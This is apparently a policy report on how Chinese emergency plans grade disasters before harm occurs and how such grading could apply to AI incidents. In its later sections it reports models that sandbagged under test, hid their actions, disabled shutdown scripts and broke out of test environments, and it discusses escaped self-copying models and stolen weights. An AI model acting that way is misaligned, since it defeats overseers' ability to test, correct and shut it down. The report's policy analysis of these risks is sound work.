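A laboratory result can change the grade even if there are no new patients. An unidentified illness in one city normally stays below the top grade. Once doctors show that a new virus causes it, the criterion for new diseases applies, and they need only evidence that it is spreading to reach the top grade.

### When a pathogen goes missing

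The clause on lost pathogens applies even if no one has fallen ill. It covers the loss of virulent bacterial strains, virus strains and other disease agents (烈性病菌株、毒株、致病因子). China CDC's English page translates 烈性 as "highly contagious", but "virulent" is closer, so the Chinese wording arguably also covers anthrax, which rarely passes from person to person.

Officials need to know only what the sample was and that the laboratory no longer has it, because the pathogen's danger is already known from medicine. They do not have to predict what a thief might do or how many people might fall ill. The environmental plan grades the loss of a highly dangerous radioactive source lower, as major. The health plan does not explain its higher grade, but one possible reason is that a pathogen, unlike a radioactive source, can multiply.

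The clause has no list of strains, no minimum quantity and no rule on how long a sample must be missing. If a technician puts a vial of plague bacteria in the wrong freezer on Friday and finds it on Monday, the temporary loss arguably counts as an especially major event. A manager who expects that grade has a reason to search quietly before telling anyone.

### Magnitude first, deaths later

Earthquake grades depend on deaths, but rescuers may need days to count them. Seismologists can measure an earthquake's magnitude within minutes, so officials assign an initial grade based on the magnitude and the area's population.

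The State Council (2025) published a new national earthquake plan in its gazette of October 30, 2025. China Daily's *Govt policy moves from past week* (2025) reports that the plan lowers the death thresholds. The table compares the new thresholds with the older ones in the Baotou and Nanjing city plans, which count missing people as dead, and with the magnitudes in Inner Mongolia's earthquake plan of December 2025.

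| Severity grade | Deaths, older city plans | Deaths, 2025 national plan | Magnitude in a key area of Inner Mongolia | Response level in Inner Mongolia |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Especially major | 300 or more | Over 200 | 7.0 or more | I |
| Major | 50 to 299 | 30 to 200 | 6.5 to 6.9 | II |
| Large | 10 to 49 | 10 to 30 | 6.0 to 6.4 | III |
| General | Under 10 | Under 10 (implied) | 5.0 to 5.9 | IV |

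In Inner Mongolia, either the initial grade or the magnitude can trigger the response. Magnitude can trigger it only in "key areas", which are the seats of city and league (prefecture-level) governments and places with an average of at least 200 people per square kilometer. This is because the same shaking kills more people where more people live. If strong shaking kills one in 1,000 of the people it reaches, an earthquake that exposes 100,000 people to it kills 100 and is graded major, while one that exposes 5,000 kills five and is graded general.

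Local planners grade the same magnitude differently. An earthquake of magnitude 4.0 to 4.9 inside Nanjing, a crowded city in eastern China, is provisionally graded large. The same earthquake would fall below the lowest magnitude in Inner Mongolia's table. Baotou, a city in Inner Mongolia, pairs magnitudes of 6.0 to 6.9 in its denser areas with 50 to 299 deaths, while the region's newer plan starts only a Level III response for earthquakes below 6.5.

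After a strong earthquake, Inner Mongolia's earthquake bureau reports the time, place, magnitude and depth, gives an initial assessment of the damage and proposes a response level. The earthquake command's office passes a proposal to the command. The region's Party committee and government must approve a Level I, II or III response, while the head of the command can approve Level IV. Departments start their own emergency work in the meantime. As reports come in, the body that started the response can raise or lower the level.

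An earthquake in Tibet shows how much population affects the response level. At 22:33 on October 22, 2026, a magnitude 7.0 earthquake struck Baqing county at a depth of 10 kilometers. The area is about 4,800 meters above sea level and sparsely populated. Less than two hours later, Xinhua reported that the national authorities had started a Level IV response, the lowest. In a key area of Inner Mongolia, an earthquake of the same magnitude would have triggered Level I.

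Xinhua reported that by the next morning, officials knew of 16 deaths and 54 injuries and had raised the response to Level III. Sixteen deaths fall in the range for a large earthquake, so the first estimate was one grade too low. Despite the low estimate, tents, quilts and prefabricated houses had begun to arrive by 4:30 a.m., and by 6:30 a.m. 120 firefighters were in the disaster area, with another 230 on the way.

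### Four emergency states at a nuclear plant

The 2013 revision of the National Nuclear Emergency Plan defines four emergency states by the condition of the plant and how far a release could reach, because waiting for casualties would make most precautions useless. Iodine tablets, for example, protect the thyroid best if people take them before or soon after they breathe in radioactive iodine.

| Emergency state | Trigger | Response level | Who decides to start it |
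|---|---|---|---|
| Emergency standby (应急待命) | A condition or event could endanger safe operation | IV | National nuclear emergency office |
| Plant emergency (厂房应急) | A release has occurred or may occur, with effects limited to part of the site | III | National coordination committee |
| Site emergency (场区应急) | A release has occurred or may occur, with effects across the site but no serious effects outside it yet | II | National coordination committee |
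| Off-site emergency (场外应急) | A large release has occurred or may occur, with effects beyond the site that may seriously endanger the public and the environment | I | State Council |

Emergency standby is the only state that depends solely on the plant's condition. The other three concern radioactive releases, but officials can declare them before any radioactive material escapes because of the words "or may occur" (或可能出现). So the State Council can start a Level I response, and the province can move people indoors or evacuate them, while radiation outside the plant is still normal.

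Operators need a more exact test than "may occur" to choose an emergency state, so they use emergency action levels. These are instrument readings or observable events agreed in advance, such as a temperature, a water level or the loss of all power for a set time. In a 2021 note on a draft guide for pressurized water reactors, the most common type, China's Nuclear and Radiation Safety Center called these levels an important basis for choosing the emergency state. The approach originated in American regulation.

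Many of these levels concern the barriers between the fuel and the outside world. Chinese plants have several barriers and five "lines of defense", beginning with sound construction and the early correction of faults, according to a passage of *China's Nuclear Emergency Preparedness* (State Council Information Office, 2016) reprinted by Koolearn (2022). A pressurized water reactor has three main barriers: the metal cladding around the fuel, the sealed cooling circuit, and the containment building.

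The American nuclear industry's guide, NEI 99-01, bases a plant's emergency class on how many barriers are lost or threatened. Losing the cladding or the cooling circuit, or coming close to losing either, puts the plant in the second-lowest of four classes. If any two barriers are lost or threatened, the plant moves up a class. It reaches the highest class when two barriers are lost and the third is lost or threatened. An operator can therefore declare the highest class while the containment building still holds.

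Under the 1993 regulations on nuclear plant accidents, the national authority approves the start and end of an off-site emergency. The plant operator commands the work on site, recommends an off-site emergency when one seems necessary, and starts early measures without waiting for that approval. Operators hold a comprehensive drill every two years, and more often at sites with three or more running reactors. National joint drills generally take place every three to five years.

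### A sign, a link and someone who can act

Under all of these rules, officials start from a sign they can observe early, use existing knowledge to connect it to later harm, and know in advance who has the authority to act on it.

| Danger | Early sign | Link to harm | Who can act |
|---|---|---|---|
| New disease | Cases and evidence of spread | Experience of earlier epidemics | Health authorities |
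| Lost pathogen | A sample is missing | Medical knowledge of the strain | Health authorities |
| Earthquake | Magnitude and population density | Damage in earlier earthquakes | Earthquake command and government |
| Nuclear accident | Instrument readings and failed barriers | Physics, engineering tests and earlier accidents | Operator, national committee, State Council |

Some of the signs are more open to dispute than others. Seismologists with the same recordings will get almost the same magnitude, and a reactor operator can read a gauge. But epidemiologists looking at the same ten patients can disagree about whether the disease is spreading between people or all ten caught it from the same animals. The public health criteria therefore leave the most room for delay.

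### The test of January 2020

These criteria were written for outbreaks like early COVID-19, a new disease that was in one city at first and had few known deaths. On December 31, 2019, the Wuhan health commission announced 27 cases of unexplained pneumonia, seven of them severe. That was far more than the three cases that define a cluster.

The levels in the next table are response levels. China CDC's levels governed its own work, while the provinces' levels governed theirs.

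| Date in 2020 | Decision | Official case count |
|---|---|---|
| January 6 | China CDC starts a Level II response | 59 suspected cases in Wuhan (January 5) |
| January 15 | China CDC goes to Level I | 41 confirmed |
| January 22 | Hubei, the province around Wuhan, starts Level II | 571 confirmed |
| January 23 | Zhejiang, Guangdong and Hunan start Level I | 830 confirmed |
| January 24 | Hubei goes to Level I | 1,287 confirmed |
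| January 29 | Tibet becomes the last province-level region to start Level I | 7,711 confirmed |

China CDC moved to its highest emergency level early, even though only 41 cases had been confirmed. The first provinces did the same eight days later. Hubei followed the next day, when the national count was about 30 times as high.

The official counts also missed most of the outbreak. In February 2020, China CDC published a study that sorted 44,672 confirmed cases by the date each patient fell ill. By January 10, 757 of these patients had symptoms, but the official count was 41. By January 20, 6,174 had symptoms, but the official count was 291. Doctors confirmed many of these cases only weeks later, so nobody could have known the full numbers at the time.

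The criteria were part of the problem. While the illness had no known cause, it needed cases in a second province to reach the top grade automatically, and China confirmed none outside Hubei until about January 20. On January 9, Chinese scientists announced that they had found a new coronavirus. This largely removed the obstacle because the criterion for new diseases then applied, and the open question was whether the virus was spreading.

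The public evidence on whether the virus spread between people was mixed. On January 11, Wuhan's health commission said it had found no clear evidence of such transmission, and the city's case count stayed at 41 until January 15. But on January 13, Thailand confirmed a case in a traveler from Wuhan who had not been to the seafood market linked to the first patients. The next day, the head of the National Health Commission told provincial officials in a closed teleconference that the outbreak was the most severe challenge since SARS, according to documents the Associated Press obtained and described in April 2020. The public learned on January 20 that the virus was spreading between people.

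The criteria were therefore vague but usable by mid-January, and the national health leadership was treating the danger as grave, but officials did not use their power to turn that judgment into a public, province-wide response. China CDC, a technical body, could not order Hubei to go to Level I, but the National Health Commission could have put the outbreak in the top grade whatever the case count. Officials who hesitated could fairly say that a false alarm just before the Lunar New Year holiday would have been very damaging, and the evidence was weaker in the first week of January than it looks in hindsight.

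The delay mattered because the outbreak was growing quickly. In a 2020 modeling study in *Nature*, Lai and colleagues estimated that China would have had 66 percent fewer cases by the end of February if it had introduced its control measures one week earlier, and 95 percent fewer if it had introduced them three weeks earlier. Those measures included lockdowns and travel limits, so a higher response level alone would not have achieved these reductions.

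### What carries over to AI

The legal wording is the easiest part to apply to AI. Regulators could write "has occurred or may occur" into the criteria for AI incidents, as the nuclear planners did, and name the person who decides. They could also consider location, as the earthquake plans do when they treat an earthquake under a city as more serious than one in an empty valley. An AI agent that disobeys instructions would then get a higher severity grade if it had access to a bank's payment system than if it were inside a sealed test environment.

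Counting failed barriers could work for a model that its developer still hosts. Investigators can check whether the model is still confined to approved servers, whether the monitoring records are complete and whether staff can shut it down. However, a reactor's cladding and containment building are physically separate, and a fault in one does not usually breach the other, whereas a single stolen administrator password could defeat all three AI safeguards at once. The count might then jump from zero to three, with no time to respond between failures.

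The public health criteria offer a way to measure spread. If investigators find a self-copying model on 2 servers at 09:00, 8 at 10:00 and 32 at 11:00, the number is quadrupling every hour and at that rate would pass 8,000 by 15:00. They can see this before anyone is hurt. But people also copy harmless software millions of times, so fast growth makes a case urgent without indicating much about the eventual harm.

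The lost-pathogen clause is harder to apply to software, because someone who steals a model's weights copies the file and leaves the original in place. A lab can see that a vial is missing from the freezer, and finding it ends the danger. A developer may not notice that weights have been stolen, and recovering one copy does not end the danger because there may be others.

The link between warning signs and harm is the hardest part of these plans to apply to AI. About 15 earthquakes of magnitude 7 or more happen worldwide in an average year, so planners can check their thresholds against many real disasters. Severe reactor accidents are rare, but engineers can calculate how fast uncooled fuel heats up and can test pumps and valves. Officials planning for AI emergencies have few serious incidents to study, and developers cannot calculate from a model's weights how it will behave once it has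 escaped. Capability tests supply some of the missing evidence, but a model may behave differently when it is being tested.

The criterion for new diseases comes closest to dealing with this ignorance, because it requires only novelty and spread. An AI version would produce false alarms and would again depend on an official willing to act on uncertain evidence. Regulators could make inaction harder by setting a deadline. For instance, the official in charge would have six hours after a credible report of a spreading model to raise the response level or explain in writing why not.

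## Capability thresholds and risk tiers as measures of an AI emergency

Earthquake planners know roughly what a magnitude 7 earthquake does to a crowded city. The nearest equivalent for AI is a rating, made in advance, of how dangerous a system could become. A risk tier ranks a model or a use of AI by the danger it could pose. A capability threshold is a level of dangerous ability, measured in tests, that triggers agreed precautions. If a model escapes or someone steals its weights, officials could use either one to estimate the possible harm before it occurs.

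### TC260's five risk tiers

China's main official ranking of AI risks is in TC260's AI Safety Governance Framework, which it has revised every year since 2024. TC260 wrote version 3.0 under the CAC's guidance, with help from research institutes and companies, and released it on September 14, 2026, according to 新华网's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026). In *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them*, Sheehan and Singer (2025) saw version 2.0 as a comprehensive account of how Chinese technical experts and policy advisers understand AI risks.

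TC260 grades risk on three dimensions: the application scenario, the system's level of intelligence and the scale of its use. Precautions should match the grade. The committee introduced five tiers in version 2.0 of its AI Safety Governance Framework. *TC260 Published AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0*, a summary by the European standards project SESEC, translates them as low, moderate, considerable, major and extremely serious risk. Version 3.0 keeps the three dimensions and again has an appendix on grading principles.

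The top four tiers have names much like those of the four severity grades, so the two are easy to confuse. A severity grade describes an event that has already happened or begun, while a risk rated "major" may never lead to one.

Suppose a company uses the same model in two products, one that suggests recipes to a million people and one that balances the load on a provincial power grid with no engineer approving its changes. The grid product should get a higher risk tier because of its scenario, even though it has only a handful of users.

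Scale of use is a poor guide for unreleased models. Such a model has no public users, so it would score low, but if thieves copied it, the harm would depend on what they could do with it.

Version 3.0 gives AI agents and robots their own risk categories. Wen Yuheng, who studies AI law at China University of Political Science and Law, said in an interview carried by 杭州网's *新闻1+1丨人工智能安全治理，再升级！* (2026) that what agents do online can now have physical effects. TC260 also warns that an agent with a legitimate task could decide by itself to attack other systems and, in serious cases, cause widespread cyber incidents "without warning" (无预警). Officials would then have no time to issue a warning color, but if they had already assigned the agent a risk tier, they could look up that tier as soon as the attack began.

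The framework is not binding, but Wen expects regulators to use it as a benchmark when they supervise companies, which gives developers a reason to follow it.

### Yellow lines and red lines

Shanghai AI Lab and Concordia AI published a more specific scheme, the Frontier AI Risk Management Framework, in July 2025. It sets a yellow line for each kind of danger as an early warning indicator, and a red line to mark a risk that developers should not accept.

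| Zone | Where the model stands | What the developer should do |
|---|---|---|
| Green | Below the yellow line | Deploy it normally and keep monitoring |
| Yellow | Between the lines | Strengthen safeguards and control deployment |
| Red | Past the red line | Suspend development, deployment or both |

These zones are separate from the government's warning colors. A model can stay in the yellow zone for years without an emergency in sight.

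One of the biological red lines, as quoted by Zhang and colleagues, is "lowering barriers to acquiring and proliferating harmful biological agents". Before training a model, developers predict its abilities from how earlier models improved with size and computing power. They test it before release and continue monitoring it afterwards. The framework's suggested tests include WMDP-Bio, a set of multiple-choice questions on knowledge that could help someone misuse biology, and LAB-Bench, which covers practical research skills such as interpreting papers and planning experiments.

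If a new model beat trained biologists on both tests, the developer would have good reason to restrict access and investigate further, but the scores alone would not show that the model had lowered the barriers for anyone. Researchers could test this by giving novices a harmless laboratory task and comparing those who use the model with those who have only textbooks and a search engine. Zhang and colleagues recommend these "human uplift" studies because such studies measure what a model adds to the tools people already have.

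In the laboratory's 2025 tests, which covered seven areas including cyberattacks, self-replication and deception, all the recent leading models were in the green or yellow zone. Later monitoring by Concordia AI, whose platform gives models a risk index in each of several areas, is less reassuring. One of its earlier reports, summarized in *10 key insights from the frontier ai risk monitoring*, found that the highest index had risen over the previous year by 50 percent for loss of control, 38 percent for biology, 31 percent for cyberattacks and 17 percent for chemistry.

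In May 2026, Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China* newsletter reported that safeguards against misuse were improving while safety against loss of control was stagnating. In August, after the second version of the platform launched, it reported that risk indices had risen severalfold and that multiple models had crossed a key threshold.

Results like these are a good reason to update emergency plans, but they are hard to convert into a severity grade. A tripling of the index does not mean a disaster has become three times as likely. Concordia AI also has no record of past AI disasters to check the index against.

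### Thresholds as an early warning system

Zhang and colleagues argue that capability thresholds fit into China's existing emergency system. The Emergency Response Law divides emergency work into four phases: prevention and preparation, monitoring and warning, response, and rebuilding. The researchers propose using thresholds in the first two, and compare this to fire-resistant building codes, which stop fires from starting, rather than to fire escapes, which limit losses.

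The proposal is based on frontier safety policies, in which developers of the most advanced models list dangerous capability thresholds, the tests they will run and the precautions they will take at each threshold. A developer prepares by writing the policy and monitors the danger by repeating the tests. If a model reaches a threshold, the developer carries out a plan it made earlier, without time pressure.

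Before releasing Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, Anthropic, the American developer of the Claude models, could not clearly rule out that the model had reached one of the company's capability thresholds. It therefore strengthened protection of the model's weights and made its safeguards harder to bypass, although nobody had been harmed.

The researchers suggest that Chinese regulators could use the existing registration process to require a company to submit a frontier safety policy and test its model for catastrophic risks before offering it to the public. The policy would need to include several thresholds above the model's current abilities. In a February 2024 draft of its security requirements for generative AI, TC260 set a precedent by telling providers to pay attention to long-term risks such as self-replication, malware, and biological or chemical weapons.

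Their argument is convincing for the two early phases. Once a model is copying itself, it is too late for regulators to write rules on which tests matter. Thresholds are less useful once an emergency has started, because they specify what a developer should do with a model, while officials also need to know who takes command and whether to shut down servers. The researchers acknowledge that the response and recovery phases need other measures. For example, they want cloud companies to watch for self-copying models and cut off those models' computing power.

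Officials may also find that a company has not published any thresholds. According to Zhang and colleagues, 12 companies worldwide had published frontier safety policies by December 2025, but these did not include the three Chinese companies that had promised to do so at the 2024 AI summit in Seoul. In a Concordia AI survey that they cite, only three of 13 Chinese developers had published the results of risk evaluations.

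### A dangerous model and a dangerous event

Unlike a severity grade, which always describes an event, a risk tier can describe a model. A model's risk tier can easily differ from the severity grade of an event involving it, as these hypothetical cases show.

| | Minor event | Grave event |
|---|---|---|
| Model in a low tier | A shop's chatbot gives the wrong opening hours | A simple agent with administrator rights wipes a hospital network's records |
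| Model in a high tier | A model goes offline for ten minutes | A model helps someone spread a dangerous pathogen |

The agent at the hospital could cause an emergency by misunderstanding an instruction and deleting files, even if it had no knowledge of weapons and never tried to escape. In *Degrees, Dynamics, and Preparedness*, a report from the AI safety organization Apollo Research, Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025) recommend looking at three things outside the model: where and why it is deployed, what resources it can reach, and what it has permission to do. They also expect that ordinary malfunctions could cause loss of control even if researchers gave AI systems the right goals.

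China's industry ministry judged the OpenClaw agent in much the same way in February 2026. In a notice from its vulnerability database, quoted by Zhang and colleagues, the ministry cited the agent's "blurred trust boundaries", continuous operation and ability to call on outside systems. It warned that misleading instructions, poor configuration or a malicious takeover could lead to unauthorized actions. These problems depend at least as much on how people set up the agent as on the model inside it.

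It is a mistake to treat a dangerous ability as an event. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) runs a test called RepliBench, which measures the skills a model would need to copy itself. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* says that even a perfect score would not show that a model could actually copy itself, or that it would try without being told. In AISI's results from the third quarter of 2025, the best models were good at obtaining money and computing power but struggled to install themselves on new machines and keep access to them.

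A model's tier is most useful when someone steals the model or it escapes, because the harm then depends heavily on what the model can do. Officials still need to know whether the tier applies to the model with its safeguards working. TC260 points out that people can remove or weaken the safeguards of open-source models, and that developers cannot repair every copy. A thief could also remove or weaken the safeguards of a stolen model. A company should therefore also rate its model without safeguards, and officials should use that rating after a theft.

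When the harm depends mainly on what a system is connected to, as in the hospital case, the system's permissions are a better guide to severity than the model's tier.

### Severity scales for loss of control

Stix and colleagues also developed a scale for the events themselves. They placed 12 loss-of-control scenarios from earlier research on two axes, each running from 0 to 100. Severity is how many people an event affects and how badly. Persistence is how difficult it is to stop the harm. From the results, they distinguished three degrees:

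- **Deviation:** some harm or inconvenience that people can contain fairly easily.
- **Bounded loss of control:** great damage that people can contain with difficulty, perhaps at great cost.
- **Strict loss of control:** permanent harm of the greatest severity, such as human extinction.

The line between the first two is the level of economic damage at which the US government treats an event as national in scale. The researchers stress that all their boundaries are approximate.

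The Chinese accident formula does not include persistence, but investigators can begin to assess it on the first day by asking whether anyone can shut the system down and where its copies are. Severity is harder to assess early because someone has to predict how many people will be affected. The three degrees are also too broad to replace China's four grades, since "bounded" covers everything from a national incident to a catastrophe just short of the worst.

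*AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, May 2026) bases severity on how much infrastructure people would have to restrict. It covers only events in which regaining control is extremely costly or impossible. For those that are still manageable, it defines three classes. In Class 0, measures at a single data center are enough. Class 1 justifies significant restrictions on infrastructure, such as closing cloud regions or parts of the internet. Class 2 justifies emergency shutdowns of critical infrastructure across a wide area, including power and industrial production.

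Gruetzemacher treats hostile AI systems differently from accidents. A hostile system adapts to countermeasures, so the authorities should escalate step by step and keep each restriction until they have verified that the threat is gone. For accidents, they should use automatic circuit breakers, like the rules that halt stock trading during a crash. The next table summarizes the situations in the paper. "Entrenched" means that AI has become deeply embedded in infrastructure.

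| Type of event | AI not yet entrenched | AI deeply entrenched |
|---|---|---|
| Hostile system, highly capable | A newly escaped model that still depends on servers people can identify | A power-seeking system that has prepared for countermeasures |
| Hostile system, less capable | A nuisance that resists shutdown | A swarm of simple agents copying themselves across many devices |
| Accident, fast and tightly connected | A chain reaction between AI systems, like a sudden market crash | AI systems that begin to coordinate across several kinds of infrastructure |
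| Accident, slow | A partial failure with a straightforward fix | Years of growing dependence until people can no longer take back control |

The most important case for early grading is a model that has escaped but may not have harmed anyone yet. The authorities have only a short time to shut down its servers before it spreads. A model's capability, its speed and how entrenched it has become can all justify a high grade before anyone is hurt.

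The classes themselves work less well as severity grades. To choose a class, an official must already have decided what measures the event requires, so the classes are closer to China's response levels. Gruetzemacher also leaves detection and verification outside the paper's scope, although officials would struggle with both in the first hours. A false alarm in Class 2 would be disastrous, because shutting down power and production could cut off food, water and medical care for billions of people. Under the cost-loss rule, a shutdown makes sense only if an even greater loss is very likely.

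### Triggers in California and Europe

California's SB 53 and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI both set thresholds for models and rules for reporting events. The table compares their main triggers, using SB 53 as enacted in September 2025 and the code as published in July 2025.

| Trigger | Does it require actual harm? | What the developer must do |
|---|---|---|
| California: a model passes a capability threshold | No | Follow its published safety framework |
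| California: someone steals or alters a model's weights | Yes, death or bodily injury | Report within 15 days |
| California: loss of control | Yes, death or bodily injury | Report within 15 days |
| California: a catastrophic risk becomes reality | Yes | Report within 15 days |
| California: outside a test designed for this, a model deceives its developer to evade controls and shows a materially greater catastrophic risk | No | Report within 15 days |
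| EU: a model reaches a risk tier | No | Apply the safeguards planned for that tier |
| EU: a serious cybersecurity breach, including the theft of weights | No, apart from the breach itself | Report within 5 days |
| EU: serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | Yes | Report within 2 days |
| EU: a death | Yes | Report within 10 days |

The EU code and California's rules differ most on stolen model weights. A company that follows the EU code must report a serious theft even if the thief has not used the model. In California, the theft does not count as a "critical safety incident" until it leads to death or injury, which could be months later.

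California's 24-hour deadline for reporting imminent risks of death or serious injury is also narrow, because it applies only to critical safety incidents. Of the four kinds of incident the law lists, only deception can qualify before harm has occurred. An escaped model that has not hurt anyone or deceived its developer would fall outside the rule, no matter how fast it was spreading.

The EU deadlines allow more time to report a death than a paralyzed power grid, so unlike most Chinese severity grades, they are not based on the number of victims. One justification is that an infrastructure failure can quickly cause further harm, which authorities can still prevent if they learn of the failure early.

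Both texts also require developers to look ahead. According to Zhang and colleagues, the EU code requires at least one risk tier to describe capabilities that no current model has, and companies must estimate when their models might exceed the highest tier they have reached. Regulators could use these estimates to prepare. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, has rules similar to SB 53's but sets a 72-hour deadline for reporting safety incidents.

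### Chinese proposals and official statements

Chinese officials have become more explicit about the need for early warning. TC260's Framework 3.0 calls for laws, technical monitoring, risk warnings and emergency response to keep AI "always under human control" (始终处于人类控制之下). It also calls for internationally agreed principles for catastrophic risks and prompt action against risks to human survival. Concordia AI reported in September 2026 that China's AI regulator had drawn attention to loss of control and the combination of AI and biology.

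Zhou Bowen, the director of Shanghai AI Lab, called for "anticipating frontier risks in advance" in March 2026, at the first meeting of an expert group he chairs. The group's vice-chairs come from bodies including the national computer emergency response team and a research institute of the Ministry of Public Security. Zhou also suggested that countries could recognize each other's test results, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #26*. If a model developed in one country then caused an emergency in another, officials would not have to start testing it from scratch.

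Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #24* describes a report by a major Chinese state-affiliated think tank that gives loss of control from human-level AI a medium-to-low priority because it is unlikely in the near term. Under the cost-loss rule, low probability alone does not justify a low priority, because the size of the possible loss also matters. The same newsletter reports that a World Internet Conference expert committee proposed a framework centered on the United Nations, with cross-border testing, early warning and emergency response.

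Weng Chunlu (2025), a doctoral researcher at the Central Party School, uses an AI "Chernobyl accident" as a metaphor for the disaster that policymakers should plan to avoid. Weng criticizes existing research for neglecting the future effects of an accident, and proposes safety thresholds, planning for the worst case, and backup systems that can tolerate faults.

Jia and colleagues (2026) grade the risks of language models as high, medium or low, after experts and AI tools analyze real cases together. They use a modified version of DREAD, a method from software security. The original method scores a threat by how much damage it could do, how reliably an attacker can repeat it, how easy it is to carry out, how many users it affects, and how easy the weakness is to find.

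Three of these scores could help with an event that has no victims. Suppose someone posts a short text that makes a popular chatbot give instructions for attacking water plants. If the text works every time and requires no skill, the danger is already high when the first person copies it. If it works once in 1,000 attempts and only for an expert, the company has more time to respond.

TC260 has also made standards for ranking AI applications one of its priorities for 2026, along with the safety of agents. Concordia AI's *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats* describes a report on agent security that proposes eight new standards, including one for classifying agent applications. That standard could cover the permissions and connections that a model's capability score leaves out.

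### Weak tests and models that recognize them

Capability thresholds are only as reliable as the tests used to apply them. The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a government research institute, wrote in its January 2026 report on AI safety governance that AI systems were becoming harder to test and that traditional management suited them poorly. That September, Wang Zhiwei, an official at the CAC's data and technology support center, said in 央广网's *《人工智能安全治理框架》3.0重点关注这些方面* (2026) that China still lacked regular professional testing for contaminated training data, hidden backdoors in open-source components and the strength of safeguards.

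Li Yangchun of the China Academy of Cyberspace Studies said in the same report that testers would keep updating the content and scenarios of their tests as the technology developed, and would run emergency tests as well as scheduled ones. This should help with familiar dangers, but Zhang and colleagues concede that thresholds work less well for threats that nobody has thought to test for.

Models that behave differently during tests are a harder problem. In Framework 3.0, TC260 cites industry reports of models that noticed they were being tested and deliberately performed worse or hid what they had done. Other models altered or disabled the scripts meant to shut them down. Some broke out of their test environments into real outside systems to improve their scores.

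Testers should therefore give high and low scores different weight, because a model can hide an ability much more easily than it can demonstrate one it lacks. Officials can reasonably raise the grade of an event if a model writes working attack code in a test, but they should not lower the grade because it fails to, especially when the model has already behaved in ways its tests did not predict.

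A model's behavior during an incident can also be better evidence of its capabilities than its earlier test scores. If it breaks into an outside server, officials don't need a test to show that it can. But this evidence comes only once the incident is under way, so officials still need tests to prepare.

### Developers as judges

In a frontier safety policy, the company usually chooses the thresholds, runs the tests and decides whether its own product has passed, even though it may lose a great deal of money if the product fails. The Future of Life Institute (2025), which rates AI companies on safety, found that Anthropic had not explained how it set the thresholds in its policy at the time. Anthropic admitted that it was "uncertain how to choose a specific threshold" and shared its list of worrying biological and other weapons capabilities only with selected organizations.

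Companies can also weaken their promises. In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause development if its safety measures were inadequate, arguing that no company could solve the problem alone. Zhang and colleagues report that the policy director of METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, worried that moving away from clear thresholds could have a "frog-boiling effect", in which danger rises gradually without setting off an alarm.

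They see this as a reason to put thresholds into law. They also recognize that government rules can become rigid, and that companies that assess themselves may hide or underreport problems. Li proposes combining companies' own assessments with third-party verification and spot checks by regulators. Outsiders can also examine the policies. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) assessed 12 of them against 65 weighted criteria, adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power.

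Requiring companies to file their thresholds and test results with a regulator before using a model, even internally, could further reduce the conflict of interest. A company could not then quietly choose a more convenient rating after a theft. The regulator would already know what the model could do, so it could concentrate on finding out who had it and how far it had spread.

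## Three AI events without victims, graded step by step

In August 2026, a small security company in California finished building a worm, a program that copies itself between devices, that could take over accounts on WeChat, China's largest messaging app. The company never released it, and no user lost an account. The worm is a good test of the grading rules because the danger was serious but there was no harm to measure. Two hypothetical cases are further along. In one, thieves already have a dangerous model, and in the other, an AI agent is already spreading.

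### A worm that stayed in the laboratory

According to *WeWorm* (2026), Calif's own report, the company's researchers worked with AI to find the flaw and write a first working attack in about two days. Building the worm took another week. In a demonstration with three phones, the worm took over one account and used it to take over another, without the owners doing anything. Calif estimated that attackers could have compromised more than a billion phones or accounts. The upper limit was WeChat's 1.439 billion monthly active accounts at the end of June (凤凰网, *美国安全公司用AI发现微信内核存在严重漏铜，通告腾讯后已修正*, 2026).

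| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| July 24 | Calif reports the flaw to Tencent, WeChat's owner |
| July 30 | Calif has a working attack on an Android phone |
| August 11 | The worm spreads between iPhones and Android phones in tests |
| August 28 | Calif confirms that Tencent's servers now block the attack for all users |
| September 3 | Calif gives Tencent its analysis and working attacks |
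| September 4 | Tencent confirms that attackers could have used the flaw |
| September 8 | Calif publishes its account |

Tencent and the researchers found no sign that anyone had misused the flaw, as ChinaTechNews' *AI-Built "WeWorm" Threat Exposed as Tencent Patches WeChat Vulnerability* (2026) reports.

The worm gets no grade under the casualty thresholds, because Order 493 applies only to accidents that have caused injury or loss. It also gets no grade under the cyber thresholds, because a demonstration on three phones does not harm a network, and the general clauses on threats apply only once there is an incident.

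The generative AI guide is for companies that offer AI services, and this flaw was in a messaging app. The provider of the model Calif used could perhaps have recorded the model's hacking help as a content incident. Since Calif used that help to get the flaw fixed, Level 4 would have been the natural choice.

A warning color fits the worm much better. The industry ministry's data plan ties each color to the incident that might follow, and a worm that exposed the messages of 100 million people would cause an especially major one. By that reasoning, red was defensible from July 30, when Calif had a working attack, until August 28, when Tencent's servers blocked it. But Tencent did not receive the working attacks until September 3, so officials would have had to choose a color based on a bug report.

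A public red warning might also have made things worse. Users could do little before Tencent had a fix, and criminals would have learned that there was a flaw to look for. Officials could have avoided that risk by warning only Tencent and the regulators.

### The PHP flaws of October 2026

A public alarm did follow a few weeks later. Researchers at the security companies Calif and Wiz had used AI models to find two flaws in PHP, the programming language used by about 70 percent of websites. The PHP developers released fixes on October 21, after news of the flaws leaked.

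Matthew Prince, the chief executive of the internet company Cloudflare, counted thousands of attempted attacks in the ten hours before the announcement, hundreds of thousands within two hours of it, and then millions. Officials in Germany, the Netherlands and Japan had seen none succeed, according to *PHP2Shell ‘more complicated than expected to exploit’, BSI says* (Constantin, 2026).

Governments and companies acted without waiting for a successful attack. Finland, France and the Netherlands took some government services offline, Japanese airlines and banks suspended some of their services, and South Korea raised its cyber alert level for the private sector, according to 许, in *防范PHP高危漏洞，工信部等紧急发布提示！*. Dowling's *PHP2Shell was exploited before the patch shipped* (2026) reports that 32 British government services went offline, mostly as a precaution. Slashdot's *Zoe Kleinman* (2026) quotes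 the BBC's technology editor, who compared the flaws to an unexploded bomb.

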